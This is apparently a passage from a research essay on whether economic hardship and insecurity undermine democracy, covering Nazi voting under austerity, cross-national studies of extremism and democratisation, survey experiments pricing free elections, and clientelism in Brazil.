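A city might have cut its budget because the local economy was collapsing, and the collapse alone could have helped the Nazis. To get around this problem, the researchers looked at how much each city had relied on money from the national government in 1929, before the cuts. Brüning reduced these payments across the country, so the cities that relied on them most lost the most, whatever local politicians wanted. This method gave a slightly larger estimate of austerity's effect. The researchers also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders and again found more Nazi votes where austerity was harsher.

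Hitler published a pamphlet on Brüning's last emergency decree and predicted that the decree would help his party win, and the Nazis promised to rescue the social insurance system. In the second half of 1932 a new chancellor, Franz von Papen, began to relax austerity, and in November the Nazi vote fell for the first time since 1928. But the economy was also starting to recover, and the Allies had just agreed to stop collecting Germany's war reparations, so it is unclear how much the change of policy mattered.

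The collapse of a bank also measurably increased support for the Nazis. In July 1931 Danatbank, the second-largest bank in Germany, failed after a textile company defaulted on loans worth 80% of the bank's equity. *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, by Doerr, Gissler and colleagues, examines 209 cities, nearly half of which were exposed to the failure because they had a Danatbank branch or local companies that banked with it. Incomes fell by an average of 14% across all the cities, and by almost eight percentage points more in the exposed ones. Between September 1930 and July 1932, the Nazi vote rose by an average of 17 points, and by 2.9 points more in exposed cities. Before the crisis, it had not been rising any faster in these cities.

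The extra gain was about six points in places with a long history of antisemitism, where people had attacked Jews in the Middle Ages or voted for anti-Jewish parties before 1914. Nazi radio was also most effective in such places. Danatbank's manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, was Jewish, and Nazi newspapers blamed him personally for the crisis. Dresdner Bank failed in the same month and did similar economic damage, but the press paid its managers much less attention, and its failure did not produce a comparable rise in the Nazi vote. So lost income alone does not seem to have been enough, and the Nazis gained when they could also tell people whom to blame.

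Both studies explain why some places moved towards the Nazis more than others, not why the party rose nationally. If just under half of the cities gained an extra 2.9 points, the failure of Danatbank accounts for about 1.3 points of the average 17-point increase. The true effect could be larger, because people in cities without a branch also read about the crisis in the newspapers, and comparing cities cannot detect an effect shared by all of them.

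### How Hitler became chancellor

Hitler never won a majority in a free election. After the vote of July 1932 he demanded to be chancellor, but President Paul von Hindenburg refused. By January 1933 the Nazis had lost two million votes and were short of money. Papen, who had lost the chancellorship and wanted to return to power, then negotiated a coalition with Hitler and persuaded Hindenburg to accept it. The new cabinet had only three Nazis, including Hitler, and Papen thought the conservatives could control them.

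Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The election that March was not free, but the Nazis still needed their nationalist allies for a bare majority in parliament. Later that month parliament gave the government the power to make laws without its consent. The police had arrested many Communist members or driven them into hiding, and only the Social Democrats voted against the measure.

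A few men around the president therefore made the decisive choice. They could do so because power was already concentrated, with chancellors since 1930 governing largely through presidential decrees instead of parliamentary majorities. Voters also contributed, because in July 1932, 52% of them chose the Nazis or the Communists, who both wanted to abolish the republic, and this left almost no chance of a democratic majority. Without the Depression, Papen would have had little reason to bargain with Hitler, whose party had 12 seats before the election of 1930.

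### Why the Depression destroyed some democracies and not others

Germany was unusual, so generalising from it is risky. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, by De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, covers 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. It compares each country's last election before the Depression with the later one in which extremists did best. The average vote share of fascist and other far-right parties that opposed the political system rose from 1.2% to 7.4%. The typical country changed much less, with the median rising from zero to 1.8%. These parties won about a quarter of the vote in Romania and Hungary but nothing in the United States, Canada or Australia.

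Growth over three years or more had a consistent effect on the far-right vote, but a single bad year did not, perhaps because people can put up with one if they expect the next to be better. A country's past also mattered. In countries that had been democracies before 1914, the far-right vote rose by less than 1.5 points after 1929. In countries that had lost the First World War, it rose by more than eight points, even excluding Germany, compared with 2.5 points elsewhere. Religious and ethnic divisions did not have the effect many writers had expected.

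The slump accounts for only part of the far right's gains in Germany. German output grew by about 18% in the three years to 1928 and fell by about 16% in the three years to 1932. In a country with no democracy before the war, de Bromhead and colleagues associate a reversal of that size with 7.8 extra percentage points of the vote for the far right, but the actual increase was around 40. If the older nationalist parties are counted as far-right throughout the period, the increase shrinks to 19 points, and the slump accounts for about two-fifths of it. The estimates use only about 125 elections, too few to separate the effect of a long democratic history from the many other differences between countries with old democracies and the rest.

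Communists gained surprisingly little from what they regarded as the crisis of capitalism, and their vote was not clearly connected to economic growth. One reason may be that in 1928 Moscow ordered Communist parties to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances on the left. Fascists promised to intervene in the economy at once. The same hardship could therefore help one extreme much more than the other, depending on what the parties did.

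The extremist vote is also an incomplete guide to whether a democracy will fall. In Argentina, parties that opposed the political system won only 0.5% of the vote in 1930, but that September the army overthrew the elected president. In Estonia in 1934, the head of government, Konstantin Päts, declared a state of emergency before an election that a far-right movement looked likely to win. He arrested its leaders and then ruled as a dictator.

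Belgium remained a democracy until Germany invaded, even though far-right parties won almost 19% of the vote there in 1936, more than the Nazis had won in 1930. The following year Léon Degrelle, who led the largest of these parties, forced a by-election in Brussels. The Catholics, Liberals, Socialists and Communists all supported the prime minister against him, the head of the Belgian Church condemned him, and he lost by a huge margin.

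The United States had a slump about as severe as Germany's. In 1932 Americans voted out President Herbert Hoover, much as Germans had deserted their own governing parties, but the main alternative was Franklin Roosevelt, who intended to keep the constitution. His government provided relief and public works. In 1937 Roosevelt tried to add judges to the Supreme Court, which had struck down some of his laws, but a Senate controlled by his own party stopped him. Competitive elections continued despite the hardship and a very popular president, although southern states prevented most Black citizens from voting.

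In Sweden, the Social Democrats took office in 1932 and needed support from another party. In 1933 they made a deal with the Agrarian Party, which accepted public works for the unemployed in return for higher farm prices. The Swedish far right never reached 1% of the vote. In Germany, the Nazis published a detailed programme for farmers in 1930 and won over many in Protestant areas who felt that nobody else would help them. Farmers were struggling in both countries, but in Sweden a democratic government gave them benefits that they could lose if democracy fell.

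These cases fit Roosevelt's view that relief protects democracy, but they don't prove it. Unlike Germany, neither country had lost the First World War, and American democracy was much older than Germany's. The effect of relief would be easier to isolate if some governments had handed it out at random.

Crises in other periods suggest that the kind of crisis matters too. *Going to extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers 20 democracies since 1870. According to their VoxEU article, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, the data include more than 800 elections and 100 financial crises. Far-right parties increased their vote share by about a third on average in the five years after a financial crisis, for instance from 6% to 8%. There was no similar increase after ordinary recessions or severe economic shocks that did not start in the financial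 system.

Losing income is not enough to make people vote for the far right, since the effect of a deep recession depends on how it began. Perhaps people are more forgiving when they can blame bad luck than when they hold bankers and politicians responsible. The different effects of the Danatbank and Dresdner Bank failures are consistent with this. Bruegel's *The predictability of political extremism* quotes the researchers' finding that far-right voting is usually back to normal a decade after the crisis. Most of the countries they studied remained democracies throughout, so a surge in the far-right vote is at most a warning that a democracy could fall.

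### When hardship brings down dictators

If people in hard times turn against whoever governs, crises should endanger dictators as well. The Depression that preceded the coup in Argentina also brought down Carlos Ibáñez, the dictator of neighbouring Chile, who resigned in July 1931 after protests. Chile held a presidential election that October. A researcher who looked only at democracies would count Argentina as evidence that hardship leads to dictatorship but would miss the Chilean case.

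Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone (2011) tested this possibility in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, using data from 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. Many people in these countries lived by farming, so rainfall affected incomes, and Brückner and Ciccone used it to isolate changes in income that politics had not caused. They found that countries became more democratic after droughts. When drought reduced national income by 1%, the chance of a transition to democracy rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

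The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that a short crisis can give people an opportunity to demand democracy. During a drought, for example, a farmer whose crop has failed gives up little by spending a week protesting in the capital. The ruler could promise him help next year, but could safely break that promise once the rains return and the farmer is back in his fields. Protesters therefore have reason to demand something harder to withdraw, such as free elections, while they are still a threat.

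The estimate assumes that rain affects politics only by changing incomes. But drought also pushes people into cities, where it is easier to organise, and may draw foreign governments into a country's affairs. Still, studies with a wider range of countries find a relationship in the same direction. Paul Burke and Andrew Leigh's *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (2010) examined 154 countries from 1950 to 2007 and used weather and commodity prices in the same way. It found that faster growth made a move towards democracy less likely in the short run, and that falls in output due to bad weather had a particularly strong effect on the timing of such moves. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Acemoglu, Robinson and two other economists, found that national income typically dips in the years just before a country democratises.

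When people tolerate a dictator because the economy is growing, a crisis can end that tolerance quickly, as it did in Indonesia. President Suharto had ruled for three decades, and fast growth was one of the main reasons people put up with him. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, the economy shrank by about 13%. Riots broke out after the government raised fuel prices, Suharto's ministers began to resign, and he stepped down in May. The next year Indonesia held its first free election since 1955.

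### Food prices and famine

World food prices reached a record in early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. In *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East* (2011), Marco Lagi, Karla Bertrand and Yaneer Bar-Yam pointed out that unrest had clustered around the price peaks of 2008 and 2011, and proposed a price level above which riots become likely. But two peaks are little evidence for a precise threshold, and expensive food cannot have been the only cause. Tunisia's economy was growing when the protests began there in December 2010, and Egypt's bread subsidies shielded poor families from part of the rise in world prices. Protesters in both countries also complained about corruption, police brutality and graduate unemployment.

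Rulers with money could respond by spending it. In January 2011 the emir of Kuwait announced that every citizen would receive 1,000 dinars, then about $3,500, and free basic food for more than a year. Saudi Arabia promised well over $100 billion in new spending. Both monarchies survived. Elsewhere, the army's loyalty was important. Tunisia's army would not save President Ben Ali, while most of Syria's senior officers stood by Bashar al-Assad and fought a civil war for him.

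Economic hardship later weakened the new democracies. In Egypt, fuel shortages and power cuts added to the anger at the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, before the army removed him in July 2013. In Tunisia, economic frustration had helped to remove a dictator in 2011. The country remained a democracy for a decade, but living standards stagnated and the pandemic made things worse. Renewed frustration helped the elected president, Kais Saied, to become a dictator. When he suspended parliament in July 2021, crowds celebrated in the streets.

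*Food Prices and Political Instability* (2011), by Rabah Arezki and Brückner, also complicates the findings about drought. It covers more than 120 countries between 1970 and 2007 and finds that when world food prices rose, poor countries had more riots and demonstrations and their political institutions became less democratic on average. Rich countries showed no clear effect. The results may differ from those of the African study because the shock was different, since expensive food hurts people in cities but can benefit farmers with crops to sell. The difference may also depend on how rulers respond to unrest, as some grant elections while others send in the army.

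A dictator can stay in power through extreme hardship. During the 1990s, North Korea lost its Soviet subsidies, floods destroyed crops, and the state stopped delivering the food rations that most people in towns relied on. Estimates of deaths from the famine range from about 600,000 to more than two million, in a country of some 22 million people. Kim Jong Il, who had succeeded his father in 1994, ruled until he died in 2011.

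Hardship does not automatically bring down governments, and Kim's survived an extreme case of it. North Koreans had no opposition party, no independent press and no safe way to learn whether their neighbours were as angry as they were. The government gave soldiers and officials priority for food, so the people whose support Kim needed most suffered less than the rest. Foreign aid also helped keep the government in power. Hungry people spent their days looking for food, and many survived by trading in illegal markets. North Koreans' obedience does not show that they supported the government.

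Two famines in Ethiopia had different political results, but in both cases armed groups influenced the outcome more than the people who were short of food. The first famine, in 1973 and 1974, contributed to the fall of Emperor Haile Selassie. Students, taxi drivers and above all soldiers, rather than starving villagers, overthrew him, partly because of their own pay and rising prices. The officers who replaced him set up a military dictatorship, which survived an even deadlier famine a decade later and fell in 1991 after years of civil war.

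### National income and the survival of democracy

Unlike economic crises, which last a few years, poverty can last for generations. In *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), the political scientist Adam Przeworski and his colleagues studied the connection between poverty and democracy in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They estimated how many years a democracy would last on average at each level of income per head, measured in 1985 dollars. One divided by that number of years is roughly the risk that the democracy will collapse in a given year.

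| Income per head | Expected life of a democracy | Approximate risk of collapse each year |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% |
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 16 years | 6% |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 33 years | 3% |
| $4,000 to $6,000 | 100 years | 1% |
| Above $6,055 | No democracy fell | Too low to estimate |

Przeworski and his colleagues found no democracy that fell in a country with a per capita income above $6,055, Argentina's level the year before the army took power again in 1976. Poor democracies were especially fragile when their economies shrank, but dictatorships did not show the same pattern. Growing richer did not reliably turn dictatorships into democracies, so they argued that most rich countries are democratic because democracy survives there, however it arrives. One explanation is that people who lose an election in a rich country still live comfortably and would risk too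 much by fighting.

The upper limit has not held perfectly. Thailand was above it when its army seized power in 2006, and so was Turkey when, by V-Dem's classification, it became an electoral autocracy in the 2010s. Germany in 1933 was a problem for this kind of theory from the start, because it was one of the most industrialised and best-educated countries in the world.

A more basic objection is that something else may have made countries both rich and democratic. In *Income and Democracy*, Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared (2008) followed the same countries over time, rather than comparing rich countries with poor ones, and found that those whose incomes grew faster did not become more democratic than the rest. They suggest that events centuries ago, such as the institutions colonisers set up, put countries on separate paths, some leading to both wealth and democracy and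 others to neither. On this view, making a country richer would not by itself protect its elections.

Their method ignores all the lasting differences between countries, and those may be partly due to income. Political institutions also change slowly, so a few decades of data could miss a real effect. Carles Boix's *Democracy, Development, and the International System* (2011) used records going back to the nineteenth century and found that growth promotes democracy, though the effect depended on which great powers dominated at the time. It is well established that democracies last longer in rich countries, but still uncertain how much of their stability comes from the income itself.

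Average income is a poor measure of insecurity. A country can grow richer while many of its people become less sure of their jobs. If AI raised output while replacing workers, the gap between average income and economic security could become much wider than in any of these data. Przeworski's table would then give little reason to expect democracy to survive in a rich country where many people had no secure share of the wealth.

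Premise (4) was that insecurity raises acceptance of authoritarian rule. The historical evidence better supports the claim that insecurity weakens whoever is in power, and that parties, institutions and elites determine who gains from it. Democracies have an advantage because voters can punish a government without abolishing elections, whereas people who want to remove a dictator may have to bring down the whole system. Democracy is in most danger when voters hold all the moderate parties responsible for their hardship. In Germany, the Social Democrats had tolerated Brüning's cuts to keep Hitler out, and by 1932 the largest parties that could say they had opposed the cuts were the Nazis and the Communists.

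## Whether people would trade free elections for income and safety

A German shopkeeper who voted for the Nazis to get cheap credit was also voting to end free elections, but his vote doesn't show how much he valued free elections. Researchers have tried to measure how much people value them by asking people to choose between hypothetical societies with different features.

### What people say when democracy costs nothing

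In almost every country in the large international surveys, more than 90% of people say they prefer democracy to alternatives such as military rule, as Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023) point out in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*. But the question doesn't require people to give anything up for democracy. Someone who would swap elections for a slightly larger salary can give the same answer as someone who would go to prison for them, and someone who wants a dictator may hide it because they expect disapproval.

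People answer very differently when a question also mentions something else they want. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) report in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* that World Values Survey respondents, asked whether freedom or security mattered more, most often chose freedom in only five of more than sixty countries. Between a third and a half of Latin Americans support a military coup when crime is high. But someone who chooses security over freedom may only want more police, and the survey question doesn't specify how much freedom they would lose or how much safer they would be.

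Across three rounds of the World Values Survey, economic threats, especially rising income inequality, explained preferences for authoritarian government better than social turmoil did. This fits the claim that insecurity makes people more willing to accept authoritarian rule. But inequality is measured for whole countries, so the finding doesn't show which people preferred authoritarian government or what they would give up for it.

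### How to put a price on elections

In a conjoint experiment, each participant compares two invented societies and says which she would rather live in. In one, for example, she would earn 20% more than the national average and have public health care, but there would be no free elections. In the other, she would earn 10% less than the average and pay for her own doctor, but people would choose their government. A computer picks each feature at random, so over thousands of choices, the societies with and without free elections are alike, on average, in every other listed feature. If people choose the ones with free elections more often, the elections must be the reason. Participants also have less reason to hide their preferences, because someone who picks a society without elections can say she did it for the health care.

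Suppose people choose societies with free elections 60% of the time and societies without them 40% of the time, so elections raise the chance that a society is chosen by 20 percentage points. If extra personal income equal to the country's average raises that chance by 10 points, elections are worth twice the average income. Someone earning the average would need to earn three times as much to make up for losing elections. Economists call this extra income willingness to pay, although it is the compensation people would demand.

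### Prices in ten countries

Adserà and colleagues (2023) asked about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States to choose one society from each of seven pairs. Free elections mattered more than any other feature. To give them up, people would have needed extra income worth 168% of the national average in Brazil, 236% in France and 219% in the United States. The French valued public health insurance almost as highly, at 200%. The researchers estimated that about three-quarters of people would prefer a society with free elections to an otherwise identical one without them. Most of the others disliked elections only slightly. Incomes would have to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France, and 500% in the United States, before a majority preferred a society without elections.

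These figures rely heavily on extrapolation, because the highest income in the experiment was 1.25 times the average. The 2026 study included incomes up to 2.8 times the average, and also described how often people in each society were afraid to walk alone at night. It surveyed eight countries in spring 2025, with about 2,000 people in most of them.

| Country | How much free elections raise the chance that people choose a society | Extra income worth as much as elections (share of national average) | Extra days in every 100 without fear worth as much as elections |
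|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 48 points | 196% | 98 |
| United States | 26 points | 125% | 46 |
| Mexico | 29 points | 104% | 51 |
| South Africa | 24 points | 96% | 60 |
| Philippines | 19 points | 78% | 45 |
| India (cities) | 10 points | 58% | 23 |
| Singapore | 15 points | 43% | 15 |
| China (cities) | 9 points | 26% | 15 |

The average Chinese respondent would give up elections for about a quarter of the national average income. The average American would want twice the national average, according to the study's abstract, but the main estimate is 125%. Counting only the first of each person's eight choices raises the American figure to 216% and doubles the Chinese figure to 52%. Figures were higher on the first choice in all eight countries, perhaps because people cared less about elections as the task went on, or because they answered more carefully once they were used to it. Either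 way, the gap between China and the Americas is easier to trust than any single estimate.

The price was low in China because free elections affected respondents' choices less there than anywhere else in the study, and extra income affected them slightly more. Some Chinese respondents may also have been cautious, since picking the society with free elections eight times in a row reveals a political opinion. Others may never have seen a national election that could change a government, and so may have little idea what they would be giving up.

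Adserà and colleagues found that country of residence accounted for over half of the variation they could explain in how much people value elections, but less than a third of it for income or safety. They suggest that weak demand for elections may help explain why China has grown rich without becoming democratic. They didn't design the study to explain these national differences. One possible cause is long experience of democracy. In a separate experiment in 32 countries, democratic features mattered about ten percentage points more to people in the United States, Britain and Australia than to people elsewhere. But people in Argentina, which was a military dictatorship until 1983, valued elections far more than Americans did. Living under a harsh enough dictatorship may also lead people to value elections.

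### Whether hardship makes elections matter less

The 32-country experiment is the largest of its kind and the most direct test of whether insecure people care less about elections. It recruited 35,281 people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and half of the countries it covered were autocracies. Asked before the experiment how well they were managing on their household's income, 60% said they found it difficult. Participants then chose between countries that differed in their elections, free speech, limits on leaders, economy, crime, equal pay for women and ethnic diversity.

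People who were struggling gave democracy about the same importance relative to prosperity as people who were living comfortably, though they reacted a little less to the features of the countries in general. This is contrary to Maslow's and Inglehart's theories, which predict that struggling people would give more weight to the economy and less to democracy. People in poorer countries also did not put prosperity further ahead of democracy than people in richer ones.

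*Are People Willing to Trade Away Democracy for Desirable Outcomes?* (Chu, Williamson and Yeung, 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States, and also found little difference between richer and poorer respondents. In the eight-country study, doubling a household's income raised the effect of elections by only about one percentage point, compared with an average effect of 21 points, after the researchers allowed for differences between countries. People who thought their fellow citizens were often afraid at night valued elections slightly more than others did.

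This is good evidence that ordinary money worries do not make people indifferent to elections, but much weaker evidence about the effect of hunger. Someone who struggles to live on their income but has a phone and a Facebook account is usually better off than the farmer whose rains have failed, and people in his position are the hardest to reach with an online survey.

Poor people can nevertheless be willing to give up elections for less money than rich people would, even if they want elections just as much, because they need the money more. Suppose elections raise the chance that people choose a society by 0.20 among rich and poor alike. If extra income equal to the average income raises that chance by 0.40 among poor people and by 0.10 among rich people, elections are worth half an average income to the poor and two average incomes to the rich.

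Adserà and colleagues found this pattern when they compared societies that offered people less than the average income with societies that offered them more. Elections affected people's choices about equally in both cases. But people facing a low income would give up elections for extra income worth 20% to 50% of the national average (about 75% in Argentina), while those facing a high income wanted 50% to 100%. The researchers think this may be one reason why democracies last longer in rich countries. It also means a ruler with a limited budget can buy more toleration from poor people than from rich ones, even if the poor would much rather vote. The accounts clerk, for example, might value elections as much as ever after losing her job, but accept an offer she would have refused while employed.

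The results of one experiment on Americans seem to conflict with this. Nisbet and Mortenson (2025), in *Benefit Seekers or Principle Holders?*, found that people generally preferred the rule of law, political equality and freedom of expression, but that these preferences weakened markedly in scenarios of economic disadvantage. The results may differ because Nisbet and Mortenson tested a wider set of principles than free elections, and people may defend those principles less firmly. They also had in mind hardship that makes housing and health care difficult to afford, which is closer to basic-needs insecurity than a below-average salary is.

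They suggest that their results help explain why warnings that democracy was "on the ballot" did not work in the 2024 American presidential election. That is possible, but an experiment with invented scenarios cannot show why people voted as they did. Many of Donald Trump's supporters thought he was the one defending democracy, in which case they were not trading it for anything.

### Physical safety

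People seem more willing to give up free elections for safety than for money. In a study by Chu and colleagues, describing a country as "very safe" rather than "very dangerous" raised the chance that people chose it by 21 percentage points. Respondents were five points more likely to choose a very safe country without free elections than a very dangerous one with them, but they preferred a "somewhat dangerous" country with elections to a very safe one without them. When they could be richer than most people in a country without elections or poorer than most in a country with them, they were four points more likely to choose the country with elections.

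The results of the eight-country study are similar. On average, respondents took the difference between being "frequently" and "rarely" afraid at night to mean about 47 or 48 days in every 100. According to the table above, Americans would value a reduction of that size about as much as free elections, while people in China and Singapore would value it about three times as much as free elections. Only in Argentina would it be worth far less than free elections.

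In the 32-country experiment, by contrast, crime had no significant effect on which country people chose. Chu and colleagues think this is because the experiment described crime as high or low, which is more abstract than calling a country very dangerous. Another explanation is that many respondents lived in places with a lot of crime and had grown used to it. If so, a sudden rise in violence may threaten democracy more than a high but steady murder rate.

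Chu and colleagues found that respondents who said democracy was very important to them were less willing than others to trade it for wealth, but about as willing to trade it for safety. Authoritarian governments could therefore gain support by convincing people that elections come with danger, even if those people still value democracy. This gives these governments a good reason to portray democracies as violent, as Chinese state media do with American crime.

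### Elections and limits on leaders

According to the idea of an authoritarian social contract, citizens accept fewer political rights as long as the ruler provides prosperity or safety. This toleration should end when the ruler stops providing them, as it did for Suharto in Indonesia. The experiments suggest that people would accept such an arrangement more readily if they could keep their elections.

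In the 32-country experiment, free and fair elections raised the chance that people chose a country by 16 percentage points, and a prosperous economy raised it by 15. Free speech mattered slightly less than prosperity, and limits on the leader's power mattered much less. Chu and colleagues found the same order. Replacing free elections with another way of choosing leaders, such as a coup or hereditary succession, lowered the chance of choosing a country by 14 to 21 points. Severe repression of speech and protest lowered it by 12, and a leader who could almost always bypass parliament and the courts lowered it by 7.

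The order matters most when people must choose between democracy and something else they want. Respondents were four points more likely to pick a country where they would be rich under an unchecked leader than one where they would be poor under a checked leader. They were 15 points more likely to pick a very safe country with an unchecked leader than a very dangerous one whose leader had to obey the courts. They also gave up free speech for safety, but were almost evenly divided over giving it up for personal wealth.

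Many people may not realise that they give up part of democracy when they accept a leader without limits. Participants in the 32-country experiment also rated how democratic each invented country was, and limits on the leader affected their ratings far less than elections or free speech did. This helps a ruler who wants to keep holding elections without losing them. A court that can overrule him is one of the main safeguards of a fair election, but voters may see it as an obstacle to getting things done.

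In 2021 El Salvador's new parliament, which President Nayib Bukele's party controlled, replaced the judges of the country's highest constitutional court. In March 2022 parliament suspended several constitutional rights to fight the gangs, and police and soldiers then arrested tens of thousands of people. The murder rate fell steeply. In February 2024 Bukele won re-election with about 85% of the vote, although the constitution had long barred presidents from serving two terms in a row. At that point, Salvadorans had not had to give up voting to feel safer. In 2025 parliament abolished presidential term limits.

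Experiments with invented politicians also suggest that voters tolerate attacks on democracy that stop short of abolishing elections. In *Democracy in America?* (2020), the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik asked Americans to choose between candidates, some of whom held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of their party and its policies. Adserà and colleagues reply that these violations were fairly minor and that people resist major ones, which should make it hard for a leader to dismantle democracy and keep his voters. This depends on voters recognising when minor violations have added up to a major one. But people tend to judge an election as fair when their own party wins, so the supporters of a leader who changes the rules in his favour may be the least likely to notice.

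### Invented societies and real rulers

The choices in these experiments were hypothetical, so they may not predict how people would act. Someone who chose a society without elections might feel quite differently if soldiers closed the polling stations, and someone who chose elections might not be willing to march for them. People who take online surveys also tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than the rest of the population. This is less of a worry in the 32-country experiment because its results were consistent across the main demographic groups, but people who never answer surveys may still think differently.

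The income may be the least realistic part of the experiment, where a society without elections always pays the stated amount, every month for life. Real dictators don't guarantee incomes, and on average they don't deliver faster growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20% in the long run. A citizen who gives up elections for a higher income also gives up the easiest way to remove a ruler who breaks his promise. She should therefore demand a much higher income from a ruler who only promises it than she would in the experiment, where it is guaranteed.

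Respondents may make assumptions about things that the descriptions leave out. If they think elected governments are less corrupt, part of the value they place on elections is the value they place on honest officials. A dictator who convinced people that he would govern honestly might then get their agreement by offering less. State propaganda could help him convince them, and people who hear nothing else may overestimate what he can deliver.

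Real rulers also rarely ask people to give up elections permanently in return for a higher salary. They are more likely to offer something smaller and more immediate, such as a food parcel or a job for a relative, in exchange for a vote.

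## Depending on the ruler for food, water and work

A family that needs a food parcel may vote for the ruler who sends it even if they don't like him at all. If an authoritarian ruler controls something insecure people can't do without, he doesn't have to persuade them to support him. He can benefit from their compliance even if they value free elections as much as anyone else.

### Clientelism as insurance

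Clientelism is the exchange of private help, such as water, medicine or jobs, for political support. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, notes that scholars have no generally accepted definition, but many describe a personal relationship between two unequal people, in which help depends on support and the exchange is repeated.

Because the exchange of help for votes is repeated, it can work like insurance. Suppose a town councillor looks after 100 poor families, and each year 20 of them suffer a failed harvest or a serious illness. If he gives those 20 families $50 each, he spends $1,000. Dividing the same money equally before an election would give each family $10, which would make little difference to anyone. But $50 for medicine when a child is ill may matter more to a family than any policy. All 100 families therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with him by giving him their votes,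 including the 80 that received nothing this year.

A councillor who pays for families' medicine would lose influence if the town got a good free clinic, because families would no longer need his money. Siwan Anderson, Patrick Francois and Ashok Kotwal model this problem in *Clientelism in Indian Villages* (2015). In their model, clientelist politicians keep poor people dependent on them by undermining policies that would help the poor.

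A secret ballot should weaken the bargain, since a family can take the help and vote for somebody else. Many people in north-east Brazil therefore reassure politicians by declaring their support in public. Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerability and Clientelism*, found that nearly half of the poor rural people they surveyed had worn a candidate's sticker or shirt, decorated their house for one, or displayed such things at a rally. This was more common where the rains had been worse. People had good reason to pick the winner, since in the year after the election 3.9% of the study's comparison group got help they had requested from a politician in office, and only 0.4% from one out of office.

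### The cistern experiment

Bobonis and colleagues tested whether people rely less on politicians when their water supply is more secure. They studied 1,308 rural households without piped drinking water in Brazil's semi-arid zone during its worst drought in fifty years. The households lived in 425 clusters of neighbours across 40 municipalities. The researchers randomly chose 189 clusters and assigned each of the 615 participating households there a free concrete cistern. The other 693 households formed the comparison group. A cistern cost about $1,000 and could hold 16,000 litres of rain from the roof or water from a delivery truck. A Brazilian charity began building them in January 2012, nine months before local elections, and politicians had no say in who got one.

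Shortly after the election, 67.5% of the households assigned to receive a cistern had one, as did 20.2% of the comparison group. A year later the figures were 90.8% and 65.3%, because the federal government had unexpectedly paid for many more cisterns. The researchers still compared the two groups as originally assigned, which keeps the comparison fair but probably understates the effect of having a cistern.

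By late 2013, people in the cistern group scored 0.13 standard deviations better on an index of depression, health and children's access to food. The improvement in children's food was too uncertain to count on its own. The cisterns seem to have made people more secure, though they had no measurable effect on wealth.

| Outcome | Level without the programme | Effect of being assigned a cistern |
|---|---|---|
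| Asked a local politician for private help | 17.7% | 3.0 points lower |
| Asked for private help other than water | 14.6% | 2.7 points lower |
| Asked for private help, among people who spoke to a politician at least monthly | 28.5% | 10.9 points lower |
| Voted for a mayor seeking re-election | About 45% (all voters at the same machines) | 10.1 points lower |

Requests fell about as much in 2013, when there was no local election, as in 2012. People also asked for less help with things other than water, perhaps because a family that spends less on water can pay for its own medicine.

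Brazil assigns each voter to a particular voting machine, which let the researchers study votes without breaking the secrecy of the ballot. They analyzed 909 machines, comparing those in the same polling place. For each additional person assigned a cistern, the mayor received about 0.10 fewer votes and challengers about 0.10 more, while turnout hardly changed. The estimate is imprecise, and it shrinks to 0.08 when the analysis adds municipalities where an ally of the mayor ran instead. If clientelism works like insurance, it makes sense that votes changed more than requests did, because people pay premiums every year but make claims only when something goes wrong.

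In a second test, requests for private help rose by 2.3 percentage points when a municipality's rainfall was one standard deviation lower. This result is harder to interpret because a drought affects a whole town, and politicians offered more handouts in drier places. The cisterns avoided this problem because there were only about 14 of them in a typical municipality of 49,000 people, and politicians were no more or less likely to visit the households that had them. People with cisterns also didn't think less of their mayor's honesty or competence, so they don't seem to have punished him for leaving the job to a charity.

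Ma, Montpetit and Nordstrom (2023), in *A Comment on "Vulnerability and Clientelism" (2022)*, reproduced the main results but questioned the evidence that clientelism explained them. The original study treated people who spoke to a politician at least monthly as likely to be in a clientelist relationship. When Ma and colleagues required more frequent contact, the cisterns no longer had a significantly larger effect on these people than on everyone else.

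Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues (2023) replied in *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that the stricter definition moved people with monthly contact into the comparison category, which blurred the difference. It also left few people to study, since only 98 spoke to a politician daily. When they separated the groups, requests fell by 16.3 percentage points among people with monthly contact and by 7.5 points among those with weekly or more frequent contact. Ma and colleagues found the reply convincing. The effect was not larger among people with the most contact, which counts slightly against the theory, though the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

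The experiment is strong evidence that insecurity about a basic need makes people depend on politicians. It is much weaker evidence about dictatorship, because Brazil was a democracy and voting for a mayor is not the same as accepting authoritarian rule. Brazilians with cisterns could vote for a challenger in secret, and a charity could build the cisterns without the mayor's permission. A dictator might forbid the charity to build them, and a farmer with his own water might still obey out of fear of the police.

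### State jobs and protest

Many people who work for the state, such as nurses in state hospitals, stay away from protests because of their jobs. In *Reevaluating the Middle-Class Protest Paradigm*, Rosenfeld (2017) studied Russia's protests against electoral fraud, using surveys from four demonstrations in Moscow between late 2011 and early 2013. She compared protesters with the wider population and found that professionals who worked for the state were significantly less likely to protest than those in private jobs, even after she allowed for their ideology. She estimates that if they had protested at the same rate, another 90,000 people would have joined the protests.

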